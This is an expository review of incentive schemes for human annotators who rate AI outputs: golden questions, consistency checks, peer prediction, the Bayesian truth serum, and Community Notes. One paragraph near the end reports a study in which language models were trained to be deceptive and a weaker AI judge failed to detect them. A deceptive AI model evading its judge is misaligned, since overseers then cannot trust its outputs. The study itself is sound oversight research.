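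An annotator who knows about the check can adjust her work to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* using a principal-agent model, which economists use to describe hiring someone whose effort the employer can't observe. The company (the principal) offers base pay plus a bonus, and the annotator (the agent) decides how carefully to work. For example, she might read 80% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest, and so get about 90% of easy golden questions right. The company checks $n$ items, estimates her quality from them, and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches a threshold.

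### Why she aims just above the threshold

Ordinary statistical testing assumes that quality is fixed. Light bulbs don't get worse because an inspector tests more of them, but an annotator's work might:

1. Extra effort earns her money only if it turns a fail into a pass, which is likely only when her quality is close to the threshold.
2. The more items the company checks, the less luck matters, and the narrower the range in which extra effort pays.
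3. If she is well above the threshold, she can save work with almost no risk to her bonus. She eases off until working any less would cost her more in expected bonus than it saved her in effort.
4. With more checks, that stopping point moves closer to the threshold, so she always runs some risk of failing.

Suppose an inspector scores each checked item, and the scores vary around the annotator's true quality $\theta$ with a standard deviation of one point. She passes if her average score is at least $\tau$. If the bonus is worth $W$ to her and each extra point of quality costs her $c$ in effort, she stops where

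$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2} = c.$$

The left side is what a little more quality earns her. Plotted against $\theta$, it is a bell curve centred on the threshold, and it gets taller and narrower as $n$ grows. Take a $20 bonus, an effort cost of $10 per point and a threshold of 1 point:

| Items checked | Chance of failing if her quality stays at 1.33 | Quality she actually chooses | Her chance of failing |
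|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.8% | 1.33 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 1.20 | 2.1% |
| 400 | about 1 in 70 billion | 1.12 | 0.9% |
| 1,600 | practically zero | 1.07 | 0.4% |

If the annotator's quality were fixed, the chance of failing would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, $n$. Because she responds to the test, the chance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so checking four times as many items cuts it by a little more than half. Liu and colleagues prove that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate in their model.

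Checking still keeps her quality at or above the threshold, but the company has to raise the threshold to keep her at 1.33. It also has to pay more, because people who dislike risk want compensation for the chance of doing good work and still losing the bonus.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, suggests a better contract, in which an annotator's pay rises steadily with the share of checked items she gets right. The paper shows that the company's loss from not seeing her effort then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checked items, so checking four times as many items cuts the loss by three quarters. No other kind of contract reduces the loss at a faster rate.

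The slow rate for bonuses depends on the annotator being able to adjust her effort finely. Frick and colleagues had earlier found that the exponential rate returns when people can choose only between a few distinct levels of effort, such as careful and careless. In the model, the annotator also knows the threshold, the number of checks and her own accuracy. Someone doing a ten-minute task online probably knows none of these precisely, so the result seems more relevant to contractors who do the same job for months.

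### What makes a good golden question

Liu and colleagues draw two criteria for golden questions from their model. The answer should be nearly certain, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, a wrong answer doesn't show carelessness. The questions should also look like the ordinary items, or annotators can read the golden questions carefully and rush the rest.

The two criteria conflict, since many ordinary comparisons are close calls and an easy pair may stand out. Liu and colleagues propose using a reward model, the kind of model that RLHF uses to score answers, to select the pairs where it is most confident which answer people prefer. They suggest that experts then review these pairs. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Expert review is still needed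 because a reward model can be confident and wrong, and an annotator who answered such a pair correctly would lose her bonus.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Each saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and picked the safer answer in each. Two of the pairs were tests, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 annotators, the tests were golden questions. The other 45 got instructed attention checks, which were the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select.

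| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if they passed | If they failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions identify good annotators better than attention checks do. This is plausible, since an attention check shows only that someone noticed an instruction, but the evidence is weak. Each person rated only seven ordinary pairs, so one mistake moves a score by 14 points. The two gaps differ by only about 4 points, and the standard error of that difference would be around 5 points even if half of each group had failed, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

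The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. The seven ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the results don't show whether golden questions predict performance on hard comparisons.

### Checking annotators against an expert, or against themselves

A company could instead have an expert label a sample of the annotator's ordinary items and measure how often the two agree. This works badly when careful people are nearly evenly split on the items. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B. A careful annotator and a careful expert, each drawn at random from that population, will agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an annotator who tosses a coin. If 90% of careful people prefer A, the careful annotator and the expert will agree 82% of the time, which is much easier to distinguish from guessing.

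Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked items per annotator. In their example, an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week. Checking several hundred of those every week would cost so much that the company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, and it would then need a way to check the experts.

Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. If an annotator reads a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and guesses the rest, the chance that her two answers match is

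$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2},$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. With $\delta$ at 2%, someone who reads everything matches herself 99% of the time, someone who reads 80% of the items does so 89% of the time, and someone who always guesses does so half the time. The company needs no expert, and annotators with unusual tastes don't lose out.

But the formula assumes that careless annotators answer at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either would make the same choice every time a pair was repeated. Since that is one of the easiest ways to save effort, a company that paid for consistency alone could encourage it.

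### Testing users who write their own prompts

For chatbot users, who ask their own questions, *Users as Annotators* proposes pairing one answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the strong model's answer a share $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose attentive users pick the strong model 74% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, an attentive user would pick it about 37 times and a user who clicks at random about 25 times, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If attentive users picked it only 55% of the time, the expected counts would be 27.5 and 25, and 50 comparisons would do little to tell the two users apart.

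The paper tests this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person's judgement. In one test, a language model trained on all the labels beat its original version 58% of the time. Dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive raised this to 64%. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model. A very large gap between the models makes careless users easier to spot, but it can also hurt training, because the losing answers become too weak for the model to learn much from them.

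No real users took part, and the method assumes that attentive users all prefer the strong model equally often. Someone who reads every word and sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the company would discard their votes. The method also shows users a worse answer alongside the good one, which they may dislike if the difference in quality is large.

### A bonus that did not improve accuracy

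A much larger experiment varied whether raters could earn a bonus. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, hired 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and marked the suggested value for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggested values themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone earned £1.95, and a random half could also win £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

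The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the prize was too small or seemed too hard to win. For an average participant, a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the base pay. People who expect to finish in the middle also have little reason to try harder when only the top tenth are rewarded, whereas a golden-question bonus goes to everyone who passes. So the experiment is decent evidence against small prizes for top performers, but not against performance pay in general. Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results on whether performance pay helps.

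The errors that annotators missed suggest that effort wasn't the main problem. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus can't make up for knowledge annotators lack, at least not within a task this short.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This half marked fewer suggestions as wrong, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. A company that asks raters for an explanation only when they criticise an answer may similarly get less criticism. It would be safer to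 ask them to explain every rating.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than pay. Among participants who had taken a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation missed more errors than those who were sceptical. They probably trusted the suggestions rather than misreporting their judgments. A company that recruits AI enthusiasts as annotators may find that they trust its own model's outputs in the same way.

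### Leaked answers, easy questions and chatbots

Annotators can get around golden questions by sharing them. Liu and colleagues cite work by Checco and colleagues (2018) on how crowdworkers can do this, and recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred golden questions. If a company gave everyone the same two tests, as in the Prolific experiment, workers who talked to each other could soon learn to recognise them and earn the bonus by reading those two pairs and guessing the other seven. The company can replace its golden questions regularly, but each new one needs a reliable answer. Announcing a test may also change how people answer the ordinary questions, as other messages about what a researcher wants can.

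A harder problem is that golden questions test the cases where people already agree. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Prolific workers matched quotes from interviews about vaccination to themes, which is partly a matter of interpretation. The researchers took their four test questions from examples with very high agreement. One was a quote about a $100 vaccination payment, which belonged under "support incentives". Someone who gets this right has understood the task, but may still be a poor judge of ambiguous quotes. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts from published studies and disagreed more on the ambiguous ones. If a company used ambiguous items as golden questions, it would be paying annotators to agree with whoever wrote the answer key.

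Annotators can also have an AI do the work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. The paper cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use AI to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using it for open-ended questions.

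These figures are for written answers. AI use may be less common when the task is to click on A or B, but it is also harder to detect. The researchers in the survey mostly noticed an AI-like writing style or suspiciously fast work, and clicks leave no writing to examine. Golden questions are little help, because pairs that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too. An annotator who pastes every pair into a chatbot could pass the test and collect the bonus, and the company would get the chatbot's preferences instead of a human's. Blocking copy and paste makes this more tedious, but according to Velutharambath and colleagues, such measures only reduce AI use.

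How much it matters that a worker secretly uses AI depends on the task. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, AI models agreed with the original human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other, and better than crowdworkers did. If the company only wants correct labels, a worker who secretly uses AI may improve them, though the company could get the same labels more cheaply by using the AI itself. If the company wants to know what people like, AI labels may be worthless.

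### Raters with no preference to report

All of these checks assume that a careful annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some careful annotators have none. They compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the study of chatbot ratings described earlier, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 were.

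Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given inconsistent ratings to exactly the same exchange:

| Their explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rater had no real preference | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from the same person |
| The rater formed a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
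| The rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| The rater had a real but unsettled view | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 don't show that 57% of all ratings are empty. They also had to infer what each rater was thinking from the content and the scores. PRISM participants rated several chatbots' replies in the same conversation, so a greeting might deserve a lower score when the other replies were better. Still, it is hard to justify giving the same polite "Hi there!" both 10 and 100.

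Golden questions would probably miss inconsistent answers, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items reliably. Repeating items would catch them, but could penalize honest people. In PluriHarms, raters' scores for two prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. Choosing between two answers is easier than placing a prompt on a 100-point scale, but it still seems optimistic to assume that careful annotators almost never contradict themselves.

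Collecting more ratings may not solve the problem either. In PluriHarms, inconsistent raters tended to rate prompts as less harmful (the correlation was −0.65), so their answers pulled the average down instead of cancelling out. The scale may explain part of this correlation, since someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Some inconsistency is useful information. A person who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on that preference. But it is hard to tell this person apart from someone whose choice depends on which answer came first.

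Payment can help raters who misread the task, and perhaps those who would form a steadier view if they thought for longer, but it can't give someone an opinion about a greeting. If the company pays a rater who has no opinion to be consistent, she can earn the bonus by remembering her last answer or always choosing the shorter reply. Her ratings would then look more reliable without containing more information about what she thinks.

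A company could instead add a "no preference" button and pay annotators the same for using it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". Annotators who wanted to save effort would press the button too, but golden questions could deter them, because anyone who reported no preference on a pair with an obvious answer would lose the bonus.

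## Paying for comparisons when nobody knows the right answer

Golden questions don't work for close comparisons, such as two decent summaries with different strengths, because nobody has an answer key for those. But the company has its other annotators' answers and could use them to set pay.

### Why paying for agreement favours the popular answer

The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays raters when they give the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same image and scored points when their labels matched. The rule is easy to explain, and the game was a cheap way to label images for AI. But Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because their partner probably doesn't know the species.

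*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives figures for product reviews that work equally well for a chatbot. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are good and half are poor, and raters like 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones. If a rater dislikes an answer, there is a 79% chance that it is poor. But because raters like nearly half of the poor answers, there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. If the first rater earns a dollar for matching the next one, she averages 46 cents by being honest and 54 cents by saying she liked the answer.

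A rater paid for agreeing with other raters would say "like" whether or not she liked the answer, so she gains nothing by reading it and might as well click "like" every time. Any system that rewards agreement, such as Community Notes on the social network X, has to deal with this problem.

### Paying for a prediction instead of a match

Miller and colleagues proposed a different payment, which they named peer prediction:

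1. The rater says whether she liked the answer.
2. The company uses her report to work out the chance that another rater liked it. With the figures above, this is 71% if she says "like" and 54% if she says "dislike".
3. The company compares this prediction with the other rater's report and pays her by a proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities.

Suppose the company uses the quadratic rule, which pays a dollar minus the squared error. The rater who disliked the answer faces these payments:

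| Her report | Prediction that the other rater liked it | Pay if the other says "like" | Pay if the other says "dislike" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" (honest) | 54% | 78.4 cents | 71.3 cents | 75.1 cents |
| "Like" | 71% | 91.7 cents | 49.4 cents | 72.0 cents |

Matching the other rater's report earns her about 13 cents more than contradicting it when that report is "like", and about 22 cents more when it is "dislike". The larger reward for matching on "dislike", the less common verdict, makes up for the lower chance of a match.

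This only works if the other rater is honest. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning each rater does best by being honest as long as everyone else is. An expert's check gives a stronger guarantee because it rewards honesty whatever the other raters do.

The payment also gives raters little reason to read. A rater who reads every answer and reports honestly averages 78.0 cents, compared with 76.9 cents for one who always clicks "like". Miller and colleagues show that a company can fix this by multiplying all the payments, but if raters value the effort of reading at 10 cents, the company would have to multiply them by more than nine.

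A more basic problem is that the company needs to know how often raters like good answers and how often they like poor ones, and the raters need to hold the same beliefs about these rates. The company might estimate the rates from past ratings, but a new model has none.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Prelec proposed a payment that doesn't require the company to know these figures. The Bayesian truth serum asks each rater for her own verdict and for the share of raters she expects to give each verdict. If she gives verdict $k$, her score is

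$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of raters who gave verdict $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric average of the shares that raters predicted for it, and $y_j$ is her prediction for verdict $j$. The first term is positive when her verdict is more common than the raters predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions, since it is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the second term's weight.

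Suppose a chatbot's medical answer has a 50% chance of containing a subtle mistake, and 40% of raters call it flawed if it does, compared with 10% if it doesn't. A rater who thinks she has found a mistake is therefore in the minority either way. She puts the chance that the mistake is real at 80% and predicts that 34% of raters will call the answer flawed. Raters who noticed nothing predict 22%.

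| | Share who say "flawed" | Average prediction | Score for "flawed" | Score for "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake is real | 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| There is no mistake | 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

Weighting the two rows by her 80% and 20% beliefs, she expects +0.17 for saying "flawed" and −0.12 for saying "fine". She does better by being honest even though she expects about two thirds of the raters to disagree with her. Raters who missed the mistake underestimate how many others will report it, so if the mistake is real, "flawed" will be more common than the raters predicted.

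The truth serum still assumes that raters begin with the same beliefs and differ only in what they noticed. Lehmann reports that people in public datasets often start from very different beliefs. The original truth serum also needs a large group answering the same question, though later versions work with two or three people. A company that collects only a few ratings per comparison would need one of the later versions.

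### Agreement beyond chance

Asking for a prediction with every rating adds work. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided this in 2013 by using several tasks. A rater earns a dollar if her verdict on an answer matches another rater's verdict on the same answer, and loses a dollar if it matches that rater's verdict on a different answer. The deduction offsets what she would earn from agreeing by chance.

With the figures from Miller and colleagues, two honest raters match 62.5% of the time on the same answer and 54.5% on different answers, so each earns 8 cents on average. If both always click "like", they match every time in both cases and earn nothing. If the other rater is honest, a rater who dislikes an answer expects to gain 11 cents by saying so and lose 11 cents by saying "like".

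This method treats the tasks as interchangeable, but comparisons of AI outputs are not. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably also prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment that uses this relationship.

### A carrot and a stick for three comparisons

Each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. Write each answer as 1 if the rater prefers the first output named and −1 if they prefer the second. Ana's payment is

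$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Cara}}.$$

Ana gains from agreeing with Ben and loses from agreeing with Cara because their comparisons with C can together imply how A compares with B. If Ben prefers C to B and Cara prefers A to C, their answers rank the outputs A, C, B. Ana then earns two points for choosing A and loses two for choosing B. If their answers give the order B, C, A, the payments reverse. If C wins or loses both comparisons, their answers don't settle how A compares with B, and she gets nothing.

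The design assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF meets this condition, because a bigger gap in scores always means a bigger majority. Chen and colleagues also assume that the outputs seem equally promising before anyone reads them and that raters have similar tastes.

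The proof starts from what Ana learns from her own reaction. If she prefers A to B, this is evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. Suppose the three outputs have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, but she doesn't know which has which. After preferring A to B, she should expect Ben to choose C over B 58% of the time and Cara to choose C over A 42% of the time. Her payments are then:

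| Order implied by Ben and Cara | Chance | Pay if Ana chooses A (honest) | Pay if Ana chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 29% | +2 | −2 |
| B, C, A | 13% | −2 | +2 |
| C first or last | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.33 | −0.33 |

If Ben and Cara answer without regard to what they think, Ana's average payment is zero whatever she says. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that raters earn no more in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy. They earn the same in one where every rater reports the opposite of what they think, but it is hard to see why raters would settle on that. Adding two points to every payment would avoid charging anyone.

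The company has to collect comparisons that form triangles like this one, which could require up to six times as many comparisons as it had planned. The payment can also reward lying if the transitivity assumption fails. In an example from Chen and colleagues' appendix, people choose the best output over the middle one 90% of the time and the middle over the worst 90% of the time, but the best over the worst only 60% of the time. Ana would then lose 0.21 points on average by being honest and gain 0.21 by lying. This might happen with AI outputs if the best and worst differ in so many ways that people find them hard to compare.

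Differences in taste cause a similar problem. If Ana likes short answers while Ben and Cara like long ones, Ana may earn more by choosing the long one. Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume similar tastes when raters judge the quality of language models' outputs, but not when they give political opinions. This limits the method's use in cases where developers most need to learn about minority views.

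Chen and colleagues tested the payment on existing data from 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned, averaged over 100 random sets of comparisons. Over 75% would have earned a positive amount by reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if they had answered at random. The researchers chose women of similar age and region who had taken over five minutes to rank the sushi, because this group fit the assumptions better, but they report that the payment also worked with less selective groups. Up to a quarter of the 249 would still have earned nothing or lost points for honest answers, presumably because their tastes were unusual. Nobody was paid, so the data can't show whether the payment changes what people say.

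### Written evaluations

A developer may also want raters to explain what is wrong with an answer. There are too many possible explanations for the developer to work out by hand how likely one is given another. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate these probabilities. A reviewer earns more if their review makes another person's review of the same item easier to predict.

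Under the simple version, a reviewer could earn money by repeating the obvious. Two reviews of a paper on weather forecasting will both mention weather, even if one reviewer read only the abstract. Lu and colleagues' second version therefore pays only for what a review adds to a short synopsis of the item. Suppose the language model assigns another reviewer's criticism a probability of 1% with no other information, 2% given the abstract, and 20% given both the abstract and a careful review. The careful review earns $\ln(20/1) = 3.0$ under the simple version and $\ln(20/2) = 2.3$ under the synopsis version. A review that only paraphrases the abstract earns $\ln(2/1) = 0.7$ under the simple version and nothing under the synopsis version. Lu and colleagues also have a language model summarise and reword the reviews first, so that reviewers don't earn money for writing in a similar style.

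They tested both versions on existing reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The synopsis version penalised AI reviews more than the other version did. Models have improved a lot since then, so a reviewer who secretly uses a current one might do better. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw that nobody else mentions may earn little for it.

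*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to score AI models instead of people. A small model predicts one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer, and the improvement counts towards the second model's score. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the predictor was about a sixtieth of its size. An AI judge did worse than random guessing when the models it judged were deceptive and 5 to 20 times larger, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was over a hundredfold. These results may not carry over to human raters, because developers can train a model on its score directly, but a person has to understand or trust a payment rule for it to work.

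### When raters all use the same shortcut

Peer prediction can pay raters more for uninformative answers than for honest ones. In the chatbot example, each rater earns 91.7 cents per answer if everyone always clicks "like", compared with an average of 78.0 cents if everyone is honest. Nobody can gain by being the only honest rater, so always clicking "like" is also an equilibrium. Raters who talk to each other could agree to do this, and others might gradually start doing it.

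The payment for agreement beyond chance and the one in *Carrot and Stick* both reduce the reward for such answers to zero. But they don't protect against a shared shortcut, such as favouring long answers. Suppose half the answers are long, and every rater clicks "like" for those and "dislike" for the rest. Their ratings always match on the same answer and match half the time on different ones, so they average 50 cents instead of the 8 cents they would earn honestly. In *Carrot and Stick*, raters who always choose the longer output average 0.67 points, twice as much as honest raters in the example above. The proofs don't cover this case because they assume that a rater can base her report only on her opinion.

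Length is so easy to see that raters could coordinate on it without discussing it. Lu and colleagues report that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar problem in peer grading in 2016. The 2016 model had an equilibrium in which all the graders relied on a low-effort shortcut, and no other outcome could make one grader better off without making another worse off.

Honest raters can also share a bias. If a confident tone misleads most of them, they will make the same mistake and be paid for it. An expert who alone sees the mistake has little reason to correct it. In the medical example, suppose she is certain of an error so obscure that the other raters will respond as if it weren't there. Only 10% of them will say "flawed", so she would score −0.83 for truthfully saying "flawed" and +0.16 for saying "fine".

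Most of these rules are also too complicated to explain to raters. Researchers often just tell participants that honest answers earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". Lehmann points out that this claim may be false, because which answers earn the most depends on what the other participants do. Participants who discover that it is false may stop trusting the researchers.

### Experiments with people

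*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. In it, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played a game about Halloween. In each round, each player secretly received an M&M or a gummy bear from a house that gave out the two in certain proportions, then told a clown which one they had. The clown paid them according to what they and the other players claimed. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' past claims, but couldn't talk. Their bonus was their average reward per round.

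| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all claim the same sweet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of groups ended up always claiming M&M's |
| Matching pays the same for either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of groups ended up always claiming gummy bears |
| Matching two of three others pays most | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group settled on honesty |
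| As above, with very little for unanimous claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group settled on honesty |
| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | (no group) | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first two rules, at most about 5% of groups ended up honest. The next two rules removed the reward for unanimous claims, which stopped nearly all groups from making them, but only 20% and 16% of players were honest throughout. Most players who were paid a flat amount told the truth, even though they had no financial reason to.

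The experiment put peer prediction at a disadvantage in some ways. Reporting a sweet took no effort, so participants on a flat payment had no work to avoid. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do better when honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. Group members also had many rounds to learn from each other. Annotators who never see each other's answers would find it harder to coordinate, unless they had an obvious shortcut.

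Tests of the truth serum look more encouraging. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third were invented. People paid by their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. In some experiments, participants also earned a little for each item they claimed to recognise. This led people without truth-serum scoring to claim many more invented items, but had almost no effect on people with it. In another experiment, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. With truth-serum scoring, they said they would donate 47%.

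These results may be due more to the message than to the payment, since most participants had only been told that honesty pays. Frank and colleagues tested this in 2017 by asking people to report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. Participants who read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top third would win 50 cents, exaggerated less than the control group. Showing them their scores during the task had little further effect. However, in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants who saw their scores without being told that honesty pays also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

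Other studies of the message had mixed results. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had people judge content, a task closer to rating AI outputs, and found that the message made their reports more accurate than a proper scoring rule did. Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on donating to a public good. 40% were in favour when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical with the truth serum. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no difference in answers about health, well-being and language skills.

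A few experiments have explained the payment to participants in full. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested peer betting, in which a person's answer is also a bet on what other people will answer. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do an unpaid chore to draw a marble from the right box as a clue. Those paid by peer betting did more chores than those paid a flat fee, but fewer than those paid for guessing correctly. This is good evidence that paying people according to each other's answers can make them work harder. In a second study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking infection-control rules by 10%, though participants also said they understood the task less well. In a separate study, a very similar payment had no effect on honesty.

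Companies could simplify the rule by choosing better people to compare raters with. Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 people on Prolific ten forecasting tasks. One group was told they would earn the most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. This group was more accurate than people paid a flat fee, and about as accurate as people paid according to what happened. A developer could similarly pay raters to predict a specialist panel's verdict on an AI's answers. The developer would also have to pay the panel, and would learn what raters think the specialists believe, which is more useful for judging accuracy than for finding out what ordinary users like.

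None of these experiments asked people to rate AI outputs, and apparently no published trial has used peer prediction, the truth serum or the payment rule in *Carrot and Stick* for that purpose. A trial could pay some annotators a flat fee and others by one of these rules, and include some pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. If the annotators paid by the rule chose those longer answers more often than the flat-fee group, they would probably be choosing by length instead of judging quality.

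## Community Notes: volunteers who are scored while they score AI-written notes

Volunteers on the social network X rate short explanatory notes on misleading posts. Since 2022, they have gained standing when their ratings match the final result, a cruder reward for agreement than peer prediction. Peer prediction may be untested on AI outputs, but AI systems have written many of X's notes since September 2025.

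### How a note gets shown

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers called contributors write notes that add context to a post, for example that a photo is ten years old. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X had roughly 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), though the volume of ratings had been fairly flat for two years.

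Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp would decide which notes appear. X instead shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its algorithm converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u\,g_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $h_u$ is how generous this rater tends to be, $f_u$ is the rater's leaning, and $g_n$ is the note's leaning. The product $f_u g_n$ is positive when both lean the same way, so it accounts for the part of a rating that comes from being on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness, which must reach about 0.4 for X to show the note. The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far, a technique called matrix factorization. It is given no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, but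 the leanings it finds closely match political ones.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters ($f_u = -1$) and 20 right-leaning raters ($f_u = 1$) rate two notes. All are equally generous ($h_u = 0$), and $\mu$ is 0.3.

| | "Helpful" among left-leaning | "Helpful" among right-leaning | Overall | Note's leaning $g_n$ | Helpfulness $i_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
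| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For note A, the model must satisfy $0.3 + i_n - g_n = 1$ for the left and $0.3 + i_n + g_n = 0$ for the right, which gives a helpfulness of $i_n = 0.2$. A majority vote would give both notes the same result.

The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero when data are scarce, so a note needs about ten ratings to be shown. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that X published only 8.3% of notes up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

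### AI writers and human raters

That delay is one reason X let AI write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Outside developers can run their own AI writers, and contributors see a label on each AI-written note.

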